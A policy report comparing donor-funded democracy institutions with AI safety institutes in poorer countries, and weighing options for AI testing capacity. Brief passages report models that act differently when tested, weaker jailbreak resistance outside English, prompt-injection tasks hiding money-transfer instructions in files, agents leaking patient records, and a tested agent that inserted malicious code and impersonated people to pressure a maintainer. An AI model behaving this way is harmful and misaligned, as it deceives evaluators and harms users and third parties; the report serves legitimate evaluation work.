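| Laid off staff | 65% | 41% |
| Closed | Nine at risk | 11 had closed |

The organisations that delivered American aid seem to have relied on it more than many of the local groups that received it. Eight of the nine for-profit contractors in the coalition's survey had received more than 80 percent of their income from the US government.

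New money rarely made up for the losses. In the IFES survey, 88 percent of organisations had received some new funding since January, but only 5 percent agreed that it mostly offset what they had lost. Interviewees in Mozambique and El Salvador said that the EU and other donors had told them health and nutrition came first. Many groups were also waiting for the US government to repay money they had already spent. By May 2025, two-thirds of the coalition's respondents had received only part of what the government owed them, or nothing.

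The count of closures is probably too low, because closed organisations do not answer surveys. IFES found that many of the email addresses on its list were closed or unmonitored. But the groups with the most to complain about may have been the most eager to reply. IFES itself also lost American funding.

### Election commissions carried on, but many of their advisers left

The cuts ended an estimated $770 million in American electoral assistance. Most permanent election commissions kept working because their own governments pay for them. Foreign technical support usually covered only a small part of the cost of an election.

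In an annex to the coalition's report, Cassandra Emmons of IFES describes how some commissions lost their advisers weeks or months before a vote, while others lost help with reforms that take three or four years. Many stopped training permanent staff so that they could afford the next election, and some concentrated almost entirely on preparing poll workers. Donors had created the same pattern when their funding peaked before polling day. Emmons acknowledges that nobody can know how the elections would have gone with support. Her organisation sells the kind of advice that disappeared, so her forecast of worse elections warrants some caution.

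Zambia, which is on the coalition's list of countries affected by the cuts, voted in August 2026. The commission kept to its schedule, and EU observers rated the voting positively at 98 percent of the polling stations they visited. Some regulations came late, mainly because parliament had changed the electoral law only three months before the vote, according to the EU mission. The training materials also contained errors. An adviser could have corrected those errors but could not have changed when parliament acted.

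Less information is available about parliaments. They stay open when a donor leaves, but they can lose the support around them. Of the 25 USAID awards that survived in June 2025, ten were for governance and one was for democratic participation, so very few can have been for parliamentary programmes. Programmes funded by other countries, such as those of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, did not depend on USAID. There is not yet good evidence on whether the committees, research units and budget offices that Americans supported still do their work after the cuts.

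### Monitors in Zambia, Uganda and Georgia

Election monitors had no national budget to fall back on. *How the US government let support for democracy unravel* (Miolene, 2025) reports that Washington cancelled every programme in its global election monitoring system almost immediately, and that nothing had replaced them by late May. The National Democratic Institute and the Carter Center, which had long sent observers abroad, lost American funding. The Fulcrum's *The new fight over election observation* describes American politicians and diplomats taking on some of the observation work. Left-wing media accused the US embassy in Peru of interference after it sent its own observers to the 2026 run-off.

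Many domestic monitoring groups suspended projects or cut staff, according to a survey by their worldwide network, GNDEM. In Uganda, voters approached the January 2026 election with little information about how to vote or who was standing. Devex's *US aid cuts shrink Uganda's civic space ahead of 2026 elections* attributes this to years of shrinking resources, which the US aid cuts made worse. The government had also been pushing back against donor funding for years, so the Ugandan case doesn't show what effect the cuts had on their own.

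Georgian monitors also face both problems. The government has frozen the accounts of the best-known group and restricted foreign grants. The German Marshall Fund (2026) warned that monitors there may no longer be able to run a parallel count. In such a count, observers report the official results from a random sample of polling stations, and their group uses them to estimate the national result and check the commission's figures.

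Zambia's monitors did run a parallel vote count. The Christian Churches Monitoring Group placed observers at 1,500 polling stations across every constituency in August 2026, and 99 percent of them reported, according to CCMG (2026). It also had 156 mobile monitors on election day and 330 longer-term campaign observers. Its estimate confirmed that President Hakainde Hichilema had won more than half of the vote, though the group recorded irregularities in 30 constituencies, according to Fides News Agency's *Church-backed parallel vote count confirms Hichilema’s victory, but irregularities and tensions remain* (2026). In the months before the election, the group had also observed by-elections, voter registration and the drawing of new constituency boundaries.

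Four church bodies founded the group in 2014. Churches have members, buildings and income that do not depend on democracy grants, and they are present in places that a Lusaka NGO would struggle to reach. This may help explain why the group could still cover the whole country. But its election statement does not name its funders, so other foreign donors may have paid for much of the work. The case shows that a monitoring group could do a demanding job after the American cuts, but not that it could do so without foreign money.

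In November 2025, a domestic coalition in Honduras that included the main private business council also deployed more than 12,000 national and international observers, according to IRTF Cleveland, an American campaign group. It is unclear how much the council paid. Business support could be another way to pay for domestic monitors, although it may raise doubts about their neutrality where business leaders favour a candidate.

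### Why the test is incomplete

The American funding cuts hit nearly everyone at once. This removes one source of bias, but it leaves few similar groups that kept their American money for comparison. More than a third of the organisations in the IFES survey were also losing money from other governments. The survivors may have been stronger to begin with, or may have had another donor.

The timing of the cuts also affects which institutions appear to have lasted. Many countries have not held a national election since the advisers left, and a commission can run one election by relying on skilled staff who will retire before the next. The cuts were also unusually abrupt. A group that could have survived a planned two-year withdrawal may have closed in 2025 because the US government owed it three months of expenses.

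An organisation's skills can outlast it. In *The Impact of Ending U.S. International Media Assistance*, Sabet and Abbott (2026) expect a bleak future for independent media but note that people, organisations and knowledge remain. Some of those people may start new groups or work in government.

Durability is also a better measure of some institutions than of others. A local NGO in El Salvador told the coalition that USAID had provided 70 percent of its income. It laid off half of its team, put the rest on half pay, and suspended investigations into corruption and human rights. An election commission can move onto the national budget, but a group that investigates the president can hardly expect him to fund it. In a country where giving money to such a group is risky, its collapse reflects limits on who could fund it more than whether it had learned to do its job.

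## How far does the comparison with AI safety institutes hold?

The comparison holds best for funding, staffing and whether anyone acts on an institution's findings. It holds less well for political resistance, because an AI safety institute that tests foreign companies' models threatens few people in its own country. The institute would threaten more people if it began testing the systems its own government uses.

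### The argument for transfer

The case for applying lessons from democracy assistance to AI safety institutes rests on five premises:

1. Supported parliaments, election commissions and monitoring groups lasted mainly when people in their own country paid for them and needed their work.
2. The same is true of technical public bodies.
3. Sponsors of AI safety institutes behave like sponsors of democracy, with interests of their own, short grants and a preference for results they can count.
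4. An institute's findings will hurt people who have the means to weaken it.
5. Nothing peculiar to AI, such as how quickly tests go out of date, outweighs these likenesses.

If all five premises are true, AI safety institutes should last or decay for the same reasons as the institutions that democracy donors supported. Case studies and the American withdrawal of 2025 moderately support the premise about domestic money and demand. The other four need evidence from outside democracy assistance.

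### Computer emergency response teams

A computer emergency response team takes reports of cyberattacks, works out what happened, warns others and helps victims recover. A national team is probably the closest thing to an AI safety institute that many poorer countries already have, since it needs rare technical skills and deals mostly with software built abroad.

The UN technology envoy's comparison of 500 teams in high-income countries with six in low-income ones probably mixes different kinds of team. There are fewer than 90 high-income countries, so most of the 500 must belong to companies, universities or single industries. The six are more likely to be national teams. World Bank experts said that 20 percent of low-income countries had a fully functional team, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*. That would be about five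 of roughly 25 countries.

Hountomey, Bahsi and colleagues, in *Cyber Incident Management in Low-Income Countries*, surveyed national teams in 16 developing countries, ten of them in Africa. Half of the teams had started work by 2013. Only one said it had enough resources. Eleven said shortages lowered the quality of their work, and four said shortages limited what they could offer. All but one had too few staff or staff without the right qualifications. Ten had less than $10,000 a year for training, and four lacked reliable phone and email. The teams were describing themselves, and the survey could not include any that had closed. Still, election commissions often have the same problem of operating for years without being able to hire the staff they need.

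Programme evaluations of this work mostly report outputs. The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* found that its African cyber programme had achieved almost all its outputs, though independent monitoring had only just begun. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists national response teams as "established" in Bangladesh and three other countries. Bangladesh's team also took part in the survey, in which 15 of 16 teams reported shortages.

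Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* describes evaluation methods for cyber capacity building as underdeveloped and inconsistently used, which prevents comparison between projects. *Cybersecurity capacity building* found no government institution in Malawi using evaluation methods designed for such programmes.

Advice on cybersecurity capacity building also resembles the advice given to democracy donors. Hohmann, Pirang and Benner (2017), in *Advancing Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, recommended that donors write strategies with recipient countries and, where possible, secure lasting support from senior officials.

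### Audit offices and statistical offices

A supreme audit institution checks how a government spends public money, so its findings regularly embarrass officials. A joint evaluation published in 2011 for several donors, including Norway, Sweden and the UK, examined anti-corruption support in Bangladesh, Nicaragua, Tanzania, Vietnam and Zambia, and found that support for audit offices had some of the better results. Auditors improved the coverage and quality of their work, but governments often did not act on the findings, a problem that training auditors could not solve.

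Audits can also push officials towards whatever auditors check least. In Chile, Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz compared public bodies that the national audit office narrowly selected for audit with similar ones that it narrowly passed over. The audited bodies then held fewer auctions and bought more directly from suppliers. Auctions have more rules, so auditors could find more faults in them. A ministry might similarly avoid documented purchases of AI systems if only those were sent for testing.

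Statistical offices have had a similar problem, even though they seldom accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The World Bank's evaluation office concluded in *Data for Development* (2018) that the Bank had done more to help countries produce data than to get governments and citizens to use it. An AI safety institute could likewise produce sound test results that no ministry consults before buying a system.

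Governments can also suppress independent statistics. In 2018 Tanzania made it an offence to publish statistics that discredited official ones, then dropped the provision the following year after the World Bank and others objected. Such a law restricts anyone who checks the government's numbers, however they are funded. Under a similar law on AI, an official institute could test a system, but a university could not publish a different result.

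### How Argentina's statistics became political

Argentina's national statistics office, INDEC, had skilled staff and a good reputation before 2007. In January of that year the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, after officials had pressed her team to change its methods and reveal which shops it surveyed. Rising prices were embarrassing before an election, and a higher official index also increased payments on some government bonds.

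The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and compared them with official figures. From late 2007 to early 2011, his data implied inflation of about 20 percent a year in Argentina, while the official index showed about 8 percent. His estimates for Brazil, Chile and Colombia were close to the official figures, so the use of online prices probably did not cause the gap.

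In 2011 Argentina's government fined private economists who published their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then began publishing an average of the private estimates. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina, the first time it had done so over a member's data. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the price index and launched a replacement in 2016.

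INDEC's skills did not protect it once the index affected what the government paid and how voters saw the government. An AI safety institute's results could become similarly important if contracts or compensation depended on them. Outsiders caught the false index because anyone could look up the price of milk. To check an AI safety institute's results, they would need access to the same system and knowledge of how the institute had tested it, which is harder to get when the test questions must stay secret.

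### Pockets of effectiveness

Some public bodies work well in states where most do not, and researchers call them "pockets of effectiveness". Sam Hickey and colleagues studied finance ministries, central banks and tax authorities in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia for a 2023 book. They found that these bodies did best when political leaders needed them to perform, for example to raise revenue or keep lenders' confidence, and when their managers had professional standing and access to those leaders. Erin McDonnell's *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020) puts more weight on the staff. In Ghana she found small groups of committed officials who kept up demanding habits together and could influence who joined them.

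Nigeria's food and drug agency, NAFDAC, is the most relevant case because it tested products that were mostly foreign. Dora Akunyili took charge in 2001 with the president's support. She replaced staff, banned imports from some Indian and Chinese manufacturers, and had shipments checked before they left those countries. The agency reported that the share of counterfeit medicines fell from about 40 percent to under 17 percent in five years. Gunmen shot at her car in 2003. The danger came from Nigerians who profited from the trade, but the president had little to lose and kept supporting her.

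Research on these pockets of effectiveness starts from agencies that succeeded, so it cannot show how many agencies with similar leaders failed. NAFDAC could also keep a product out of the country, a power that AI safety institutes generally lack. The case does suggest that a body that tests foreign companies' products can win support at home when the public fears those products. But few voters yet fear language models the way parents feared fake medicine.

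### Sponsors who gain from the tests

Sponsors of technical agencies have been fairly open about their own interests. The UK government's *Cyber and tech security programme case study* lists trade and strategic influence among the benefits of its cyber work in the Commonwealth. At the Bridgetown summit, according to allAfrica, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but also said that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft can believe both, but it also stands to gain customers from that faster spread.

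Funding for technical agencies also changes with the sponsor's priorities. Britain planned to spend £13.8 million on its Global Cyber Programme in 2022–23 but cut this to £5.6 million because of its response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (22/23)*. Australia funded 156 cyber projects worth $71.9 million between 2016 and 2024, according to the *Capacity building* page of its foreign ministry (DFAT). That is about $460,000 per project on average, which would pay a small team for a year or two. Democracy assistance grants are similarly short and unstable.

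Both donor and recipient benefit simply from having the institution. The donor can announce a launch, and the recipient gets a seat at international meetings. Kenya got such a seat without a working institute.

Sponsors of AI testing gain more directly than democracy donors did. If a tester in Nairobi finds that a request in Swahili gets past a model's safeguards, the developer and the sponsor's own citizens benefit, because anyone with a translation tool could have used the same trick. Donors to parliaments could expect at most some goodwill, trade or friendly votes at the United Nations.

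Sponsors can use an AI safety institute's test results themselves, which should make them more willing to keep funding it and so help it last. But they may pay mainly for tests that protect people in their own countries. An institute could then be well funded for years without testing any system that its own citizens depend on. Democracy donors also steered the work they funded, but they never needed a parliament's main product themselves.

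### Foreign companies hold the models

An AI safety institute usually needs the cooperation of a company in another country, whereas an election commission keeps its own voter register and a parliament can at least summon a minister. Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, notes that even the established institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that countries outside the network of institutes miss the chance to test systems that may be safe where their developers tried them but unsafe elsewhere. The UN's scientific panel reported in July that governments mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*.

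Testers can do some work without the company's cooperation. They can query any model that is on public sale, though repeated testing costs money and may break the seller's terms. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, testers can download the model and examine it without asking permission. They therefore depend on the company most when testing the newest closed models and when testing before release, which is the work the first institutes were set up to do.

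Privacy laws can also hinder AI safety testing. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias based partly on interviews with 20 practitioners, notes that an American privacy law prevents companies from giving users' communications to foreign authorities unless the two countries have an agreement. Strict data laws in the testers' own countries also make testing harder. To comply with such laws, a Kenyan research centre had to test AI safety using costly techniques that leave personal data on users' own devices.

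The strongest opposition to a testing requirement may come from abroad. The EU's AI law, which binds overseas companies, drew threats of tariffs, according to Dias, who doubts that most developing economies could withstand similar pressure, especially if they rely on foreign aid. Democracy assistance offers little guidance here because, in its best-known cases, a donor country pressed a recipient government to tolerate scrutiny. With AI, the companies' home government might press the recipient to reduce scrutiny, and the United States has been both a sponsor of AI capacity and home to most of the companies.

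### Tests that age and testers who leave

A clerk who learns to analyse a budget can use the skill for decades, but AI tests can lose their value within months. The UN panel found that models score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, that developers increasingly keep new test sets private, and that some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave deceptively. An institute that learned to run last year's public benchmarks may therefore run many tests and learn almost nothing from them.

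A model that behaves better when tested resembles the party agents in Ghana who avoided observers. Researchers in Ghana could also study the areas without observers, but testers of a closed model cannot easily study how it behaves outside tests, because the company holds the usage records.

The usual standard of durability, that an institution keeps its staff and can repeat its work, is too low for AI safety institutes. If the work changes every year, an institute must also be able to design new tests. Tests in neglected languages may stay useful longer, because models still perform much worse in many of them.

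Testing is also expensive. Dias cites a broad Stanford University benchmark of 30 models. Access to the closed models cost about $38,000, and testing the open ones took an estimated 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips. An institute that tests one model would spend far less, but most of the response teams in the survey had under $50,000 a year for all their equipment and software.

Pay is the larger difficulty. Parliaments lost trained clerks to banks and donors, mostly within the same country, whereas AI testers can work for employers worldwide, including the companies they test. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and notes that companies in richer countries offer higher salaries and better equipment. Most testers are not top-tier researchers, so the figure may overstate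 the loss. Some who leave also share contacts and advice with colleagues at home. Still, in an institute of ten people, each departure could halve the staff in a specialism.

### How governments have responded so far

Most governments have asked for more support. At this year's UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues. Fourteen countries have nominated institutions for a UN network on AI capacity building, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. They include Ethiopia, India and Vietnam, whose governments have at some time restricted foreign-funded civil society groups. No government is known to have passed a law against AI safety support, but there has been little of it so far. Democracy aid had also grown for more than a decade before foreign agent laws spread.

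Governments that make sovereignty arguments have mostly asked for help as well. Xinhua reports that Mia Mottley wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Papua New Guinea's national cyber security centre opened in 2018 with joint funding from Australia, according to the Australian High Commission's *Launch of the National Cyber Security Centre*. Papua New Guinea's technology minister has since asked for an "immediate refresh" of the partnership to match the country's "sovereign digital priorities", its Department of ICT reported, but he did not propose ending it.

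Other critics argue that what poorer countries are offered itself creates dependence. Okolo and Raji describe these countries' reliance on AI systems designed for Western conditions as a modern form of technological colonialism. They also report objections that EU-style rules do not fit the societies or enforcement agencies of the countries that copy them. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that participants at a February meeting on AI diplomacy also spoke of avoiding "regulatory lock-in" for developing countries.

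Distrust of the safety agenda is more specific. At the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Orembo, like her colleagues at Research ICT Africa, thinks the institutes neglect what she calls deployment risks, which arise from how an institution uses a system. Her example is credit scoring that excludes informal workers.

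This objection is to the content of the support, and a sponsor can meet it by paying for different tests. Democracy donors could not have satisfied Russia in the same way, because the Kremlin objected to the election monitoring itself. Dissatisfied governments can also accept rival offers from China and others instead of cracking down.

Neglect is the more immediate danger, and a finance ministry that leaves an institute unfunded does as much damage as one that wants it to fail. Dias reports that the poorest countries put hunger and violence first, and that many officials believe testing slows the adoption of AI. *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) adds that high public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI policies.

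### Testing the government's own systems

An institute becomes politically threatening when it tests systems that officials use on citizens. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and a risk model it used treated non-Dutch nationality as a warning sign. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority had handled nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry. Few rulers would knowingly fund an institute that could help bring down their government.

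Police uses of AI carry even more risk where the police protect the government. In 2020, Ugandan police said that a facial recognition camera system supplied by the Chinese company Huawei had helped them find suspects after protests over the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine. A test showing that the system often misidentified people would have embarrassed the government, even though the product was foreign.

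Elections would be just as sensitive. Kenya's electoral commission did not fully open its servers in 2017 even when the Supreme Court ordered it to, so an AI safety institute with no court order could expect less access. To be useful, an institute would also need to publish its findings before the vote, when a government has the strongest reason to delay publication.

The evidence from democracy assistance therefore applies more to some institutes than others, depending on their mandates. An institute that only red-teams foreign frontier models is easy for a government to accept, like the tame programmes Bush described, though its work can still be valuable. One that takes up the deployment risks Orembo describes would do more for its country's citizens but would face the kind of opposition that audit offices face. Many critics in recipient countries are asking for this second mandate, which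 would also make backlash more likely.

### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from democracy assistance | Transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff leave, and capacity fades without domestic money | Strong | Response teams report the same shortages, and AI testers have better offers abroad |
| A body can look complete without doing its job | Strong | Sponsors can count launches, trained staff and network seats |
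| Findings change little unless someone has to respond | Strong | Audit and statistical offices had the same difficulty |
| Governments restrict foreign-funded critics | Weak, unless testers examine the government's own systems | Tests of foreign models rarely threaten those in power |
| Publishing bad scores works where the target faces competition | Weak | AI companies have competitors, but most of their customers are in other countries |
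| Aid that peaks before polling day builds few skills | None as a rule about timing | Models appear all year, and no single date decides the result |
| An extra $10 million is associated with a given gain in a democracy score | None | Nobody has measured what the same money buys in AI testing |

The strong lessons are the safest to apply to AI safety institutes because each reflects a pattern found in several kinds of public body. None comes from a study that compared supported technical agencies with similar unsupported ones over ten years, so they are more useful for predicting what will go wrong than for estimating how much a given remedy would help.

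Democracy assistance offers no good precedent for an institution that studies technology owned by foreign companies, must constantly replace its methods and has sponsors who use its results. Response teams and medicine regulators are closer comparisons, and anyone planning an AI safety institute would probably learn more about access and skills from them than from another study of parliaments.

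## What forms of support for AI testing capacity does the record favour?

The evidence favours a small testing unit inside a public body that already has duties and a budget, with native speakers writing the tests and an international network in which staff can practise. It gives the least support to founding a national institute first and finding work for it later. Both conclusions are drawn mainly by analogy with other institutions, because no AI testing body is old enough to show which form lasts. The most direct evidence comes from three exercises in which NAAIMES members tested AI models together.

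### Three joint testing exercises

In the small pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on three benchmarks. On one that covered 14 languages, the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba.

In February 2025 the members tested whether safeguards hold up in ten languages, including Swahili. They translated about 700 English prompts into more than 6,000 new ones. About a third were jailbreaks, tricks meant to make a model ignore its rules. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Singapore ran them on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, then people who knew the language graded them too, and the human grade counted where the two differed.

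*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. On average, people found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them safely. The Kenyan team found answers that promised not to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. The AI judge failed to recognise an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal, and it disagreed with people on 19 percent of the Japanese answers.

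The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. The UK led the work on cyberattacks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the user asked for something innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools.

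*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 46 percent for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one. In Kiswahili the rates were 51 and 20 percent. The smaller model refused none of the 29 malicious requests to leak private information. The larger one sometimes shared patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking.

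These rates overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use a tool. Members ran each test only once, so a gap of a few points between languages means little. The AI judges were also less reliable than before and disagreed with the Kenyan annotators on about 40 percent of the Kiswahili tasks.

Developers have since replaced these models, so the lessons about method are more useful than the scores. For example, annotators in the language exercise could see the AI judge's verdicts, while for the agent exercise Singapore kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. The Canadian team noticed that translating a test does not by itself make it valid. One prompt about copyright infringement involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

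### What Kenya learned by taking part

Kenya's role grew from the language exercise to the agent exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded what each of the ten members did. In the language exercise, the Kenyan team graded Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. In the agent exercise, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation; besides the two leads, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. The reports credit the same four people from Kenya both times, so the second exercise could build on what they had learned in the first. The reports list them as "Kenya AISI", although the policy that would create the institute is still a draft.

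The records do not show Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. Singapore ran Kenya's ten tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Canada has no recorded model runs either, so national income does not fully explain which countries ran models. Adan and colleagues worked only from documents, which may omit some of what participants did, and could not tell whether Kenya had chosen this division of labour.

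Practice in writing tasks and judging answers is useful, and machines cannot yet do this work in Kiswahili. But UNDP's evaluators found that election commissions took over the work when advisers trained their staff instead of doing it for them. The Kenyan team has practised about half of the work it would need to take over.

There is a good reason for one institute to run everything: if ten teams use ten set-ups, a difference between the Kiswahili and Korean results may come from the software instead of the model. The language exercise had a partial solution, in which Singapore ran the main tests and Japan and Australia repeated some of them on their own systems to see whether the set-up mattered. Kenya could do the same at little cost, since Singapore's testing software is free to use. Adan and colleagues go further and propose that every participant lead work on at least one category of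 harm, including its scoring. Participants would also receive direct access to the models and keep the right to reuse the tests and publish separately.

### Start with the decision, then test lightly

The French institute advises testers with few resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests. If no result would change the decision, they can spend their time on something else. According to AISI's summary, they should also know who will make the decision and state the limits of what they did.

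Suppose a health ministry wants to buy a Swahili chatbot for pregnant women. The ministry agrees with the testers not to buy it if more than 5 percent of its answers to emergency questions are dangerous. Nurses who speak Swahili write 75 questions in the words their patients use and grade the answers, which might take a week. If the results are bad, the ministry can ask the supplier for changes, and the testers can write more questions on the topics the chatbot handled badly.

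*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that a small safety test needs few resources. It tested a small open model from Meta, using software to translate harmful requests into five languages and another model to grade the answers. On 75 requests, the Meta model gave no unsafe answers in English and eight in Swahili. AI judges made errors in the joint exercises, so a Swahili speaker should check at least some of the grades.

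Small samples find common problems better than they rule out rare ones. Eight unsafe answers out of 75 is 11 percent, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5 and 20 percent. Even with no unsafe answers, the true rate could be as high as 4 percent. If a chatbot gave a deadly answer to one question in 200, a test of 75 questions would miss it about 69 percent of the time:

(1 − 1/200)⁷⁵ ≈ 0.69

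The French advice therefore needs an exception for cases where a rare error could kill someone. In those cases, testers should test more thoroughly even if the light test finds nothing.

Guidance from NAAIMES (2026) assumes that new testers will probably start with existing automated tests. These are sensible for learning the software, but most are in English, and the ones in the guidance mainly measure what a model can do, which is not what the health ministry needs to know.

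### Where to put the testers

**A new national institute** has the widest possible remit and the highest cost. Eticas's auditors estimate that existing institutes spend about $10 million a year on average. Germany decided in June 2026 to create one. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) describes four cities competing to host it before the government had settled who must act when the institute finds a serious risk. He also points to the American institute, which the Trump administration renamed in 2025 and steered towards national security and competitiveness.

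Testing powerful agents also takes care that a small team may struggle to provide. In July 2026 an agent that the British institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively watching it.

In a poorer country, the most likely failure is isomorphic mimicry, in which an institution copies the outward form of a successful one without gaining its ability to do the work. The evidence for this risk is fairly strong, although nobody knows how often it would happen.

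**A unit inside an existing regulator** could start with three to eight people. A medicines agency, central bank or data protection authority already has a budget line and legal powers over the organisations it supervises. The unit could test AI systems where people use them, and Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends fitting each test to the system's purpose and real users. Kenya's Communications Authority is a possible host. Orembo reports that it has set up a sandbox to supervise new AI applications.

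A testing unit inside a regulator would probably not examine whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon. It could also fail unnoticed if the regulator reassigned the unit's engineers or protected the companies it supervises. The research unit in Jordan's parliament and the well-run agencies inside weak states support this option, but these are all success stories, so the inference is only moderately strong. A unit in a standards body would be similar, but it could usually only publish methods and certify products whose makers request it.

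Universities and civil society groups are the cheapest testers. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours on high-end chips to study how much recorded speech a speech-recognition system needs in two African languages. South African universities assembled 115,000 tweets in five languages using volunteers, their own computers and some paid cloud services. Adan and colleagues examined twelve such African projects from 2022 to 2025. None had documented access to a commercial model before its release, and none had secured computing power for after the project ended.

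Funding is the weak point here, and the evidence for this is strong, because many similar groups laid off staff or closed in 2025. Adan and colleagues rated Sunbird and the South African team as the most independent, partly because they counted a charity's grant as money the testers control, whereas a company can withdraw its free credits. But a funder can also end a grant early. Groups that test their own government's systems also risk the restrictions that election monitors faced.

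**Membership of a network** requires some travel and a good deal of staff time. It gives members methods and practice, but no power over companies or ministries. A government can enjoy the status of membership without hiring testers. The evidence is direct but limited, because Kenya is the only clear example among poorer countries.

| Option | Rough yearly cost | Best at testing | Likeliest failure | Strength of the inference |
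|---|---|---|---|---|
| New national institute | $10 million on average; perhaps $2 million for a small one | Frontier models, if companies cooperate | Looks complete but tests little | Fairly strong |
| Unit in a regulator | $0.3–1 million | Systems in the regulator's own sector | Host neglects it or shields companies | Moderate |
| Regional institute | Several million, shared | Foreign models in shared languages | No government acts on its findings | Moderate |
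| Universities and civil society | $50,000–300,000 per project | Language gaps and harms in communities | Grant or free credits end | Strong |
| Network membership | $100,000–200,000 | Nothing by itself; it trains testers | A seat without testers | Weak, one main case |

Apart from the $10 million average, the costs in the table are illustrative. A country can also combine options, for example by joining a network to train a regulator's staff while universities write the tests.

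### Should Africa have one institute?

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African AI Safety Institute and a set of tests in more than 25 African languages. It found that only 26.8 percent of the African states it had data for showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Orembo would place the institute under the African Union, because few of the continent's 54 countries could staff one alone. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written before the network's launch meeting, also warned that an institute in every country might waste resources, and suggested that members pool money to help poorer members take part.

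Shared languages strengthen the case for a continental institute, because a Swahili test written in Nairobi is also useful in Tanzania and Uganda, which would otherwise pay for the same work again. A continental institute could also have more influence than Malawi alone when asking a company for early access to a model, and no single government could close it.

One argument against an African Union institute is that a member state would not have to act if the institute reported that an AI system in the state's hospitals was unsafe. The institute might not report the problem at all; Judith Kelley's study of election observers found intergovernmental organisations more reluctant to criticise than independent groups. The institute might also depend on foreign funding, since foreign partners have long paid for much of the Union's programme work. Opening it could take years. African governments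 adopted a treaty for a common medicines agency in 2019, but the agency did not appoint its first director-general until 2025.

Countries could divide AI testing the way regulators in southern Africa divide the review of medicines. Since 2013, these regulators have jointly reviewed applications for new medicines through a scheme called Zazibona, and each country then decides whether to approve them. For AI, a regional team would test foreign models and maintain the language tests, and national units would inspect their own governments' systems and act on the results. This would be easier to start than a full institute, because a few willing regulators could begin without a treaty. Each country would still need a national unit able to use the results, so it should not invest only in the regional team.

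### Test sets, computing and access to models

Testers need three inputs wherever they work, and the record gives different reasons for caution about each.

Local-language test sets are probably the best thing to fund, but they take more work than translation. Dias describes how a team in India adapted an American test of social bias that did not cover caste. The team checked the question templates by hand, had people confirm that they made sense locally, translated them into seven languages, checked the translations and devised new scores, all before running the first experiment. A funder should also pay people to update the questions and keep some unpublished, because developers may train their models on public ones.

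Computing power is often less scarce than the other things AI testing needs. A Spanish-led study used one ordinary graphics card to test an AI system for fetal ultrasound on scans from hospitals in five African countries. The African sites supplied the scans, but the design and analysis took place in Spain, so a shared computing centre would not have changed who learned how to test. Shared computing makes more sense for running the largest downloadable models, which need many chips at once. The failure of Kenya's election devices is a reason to rent computing where possible, since owners must also pay for power, repairs and replacement.

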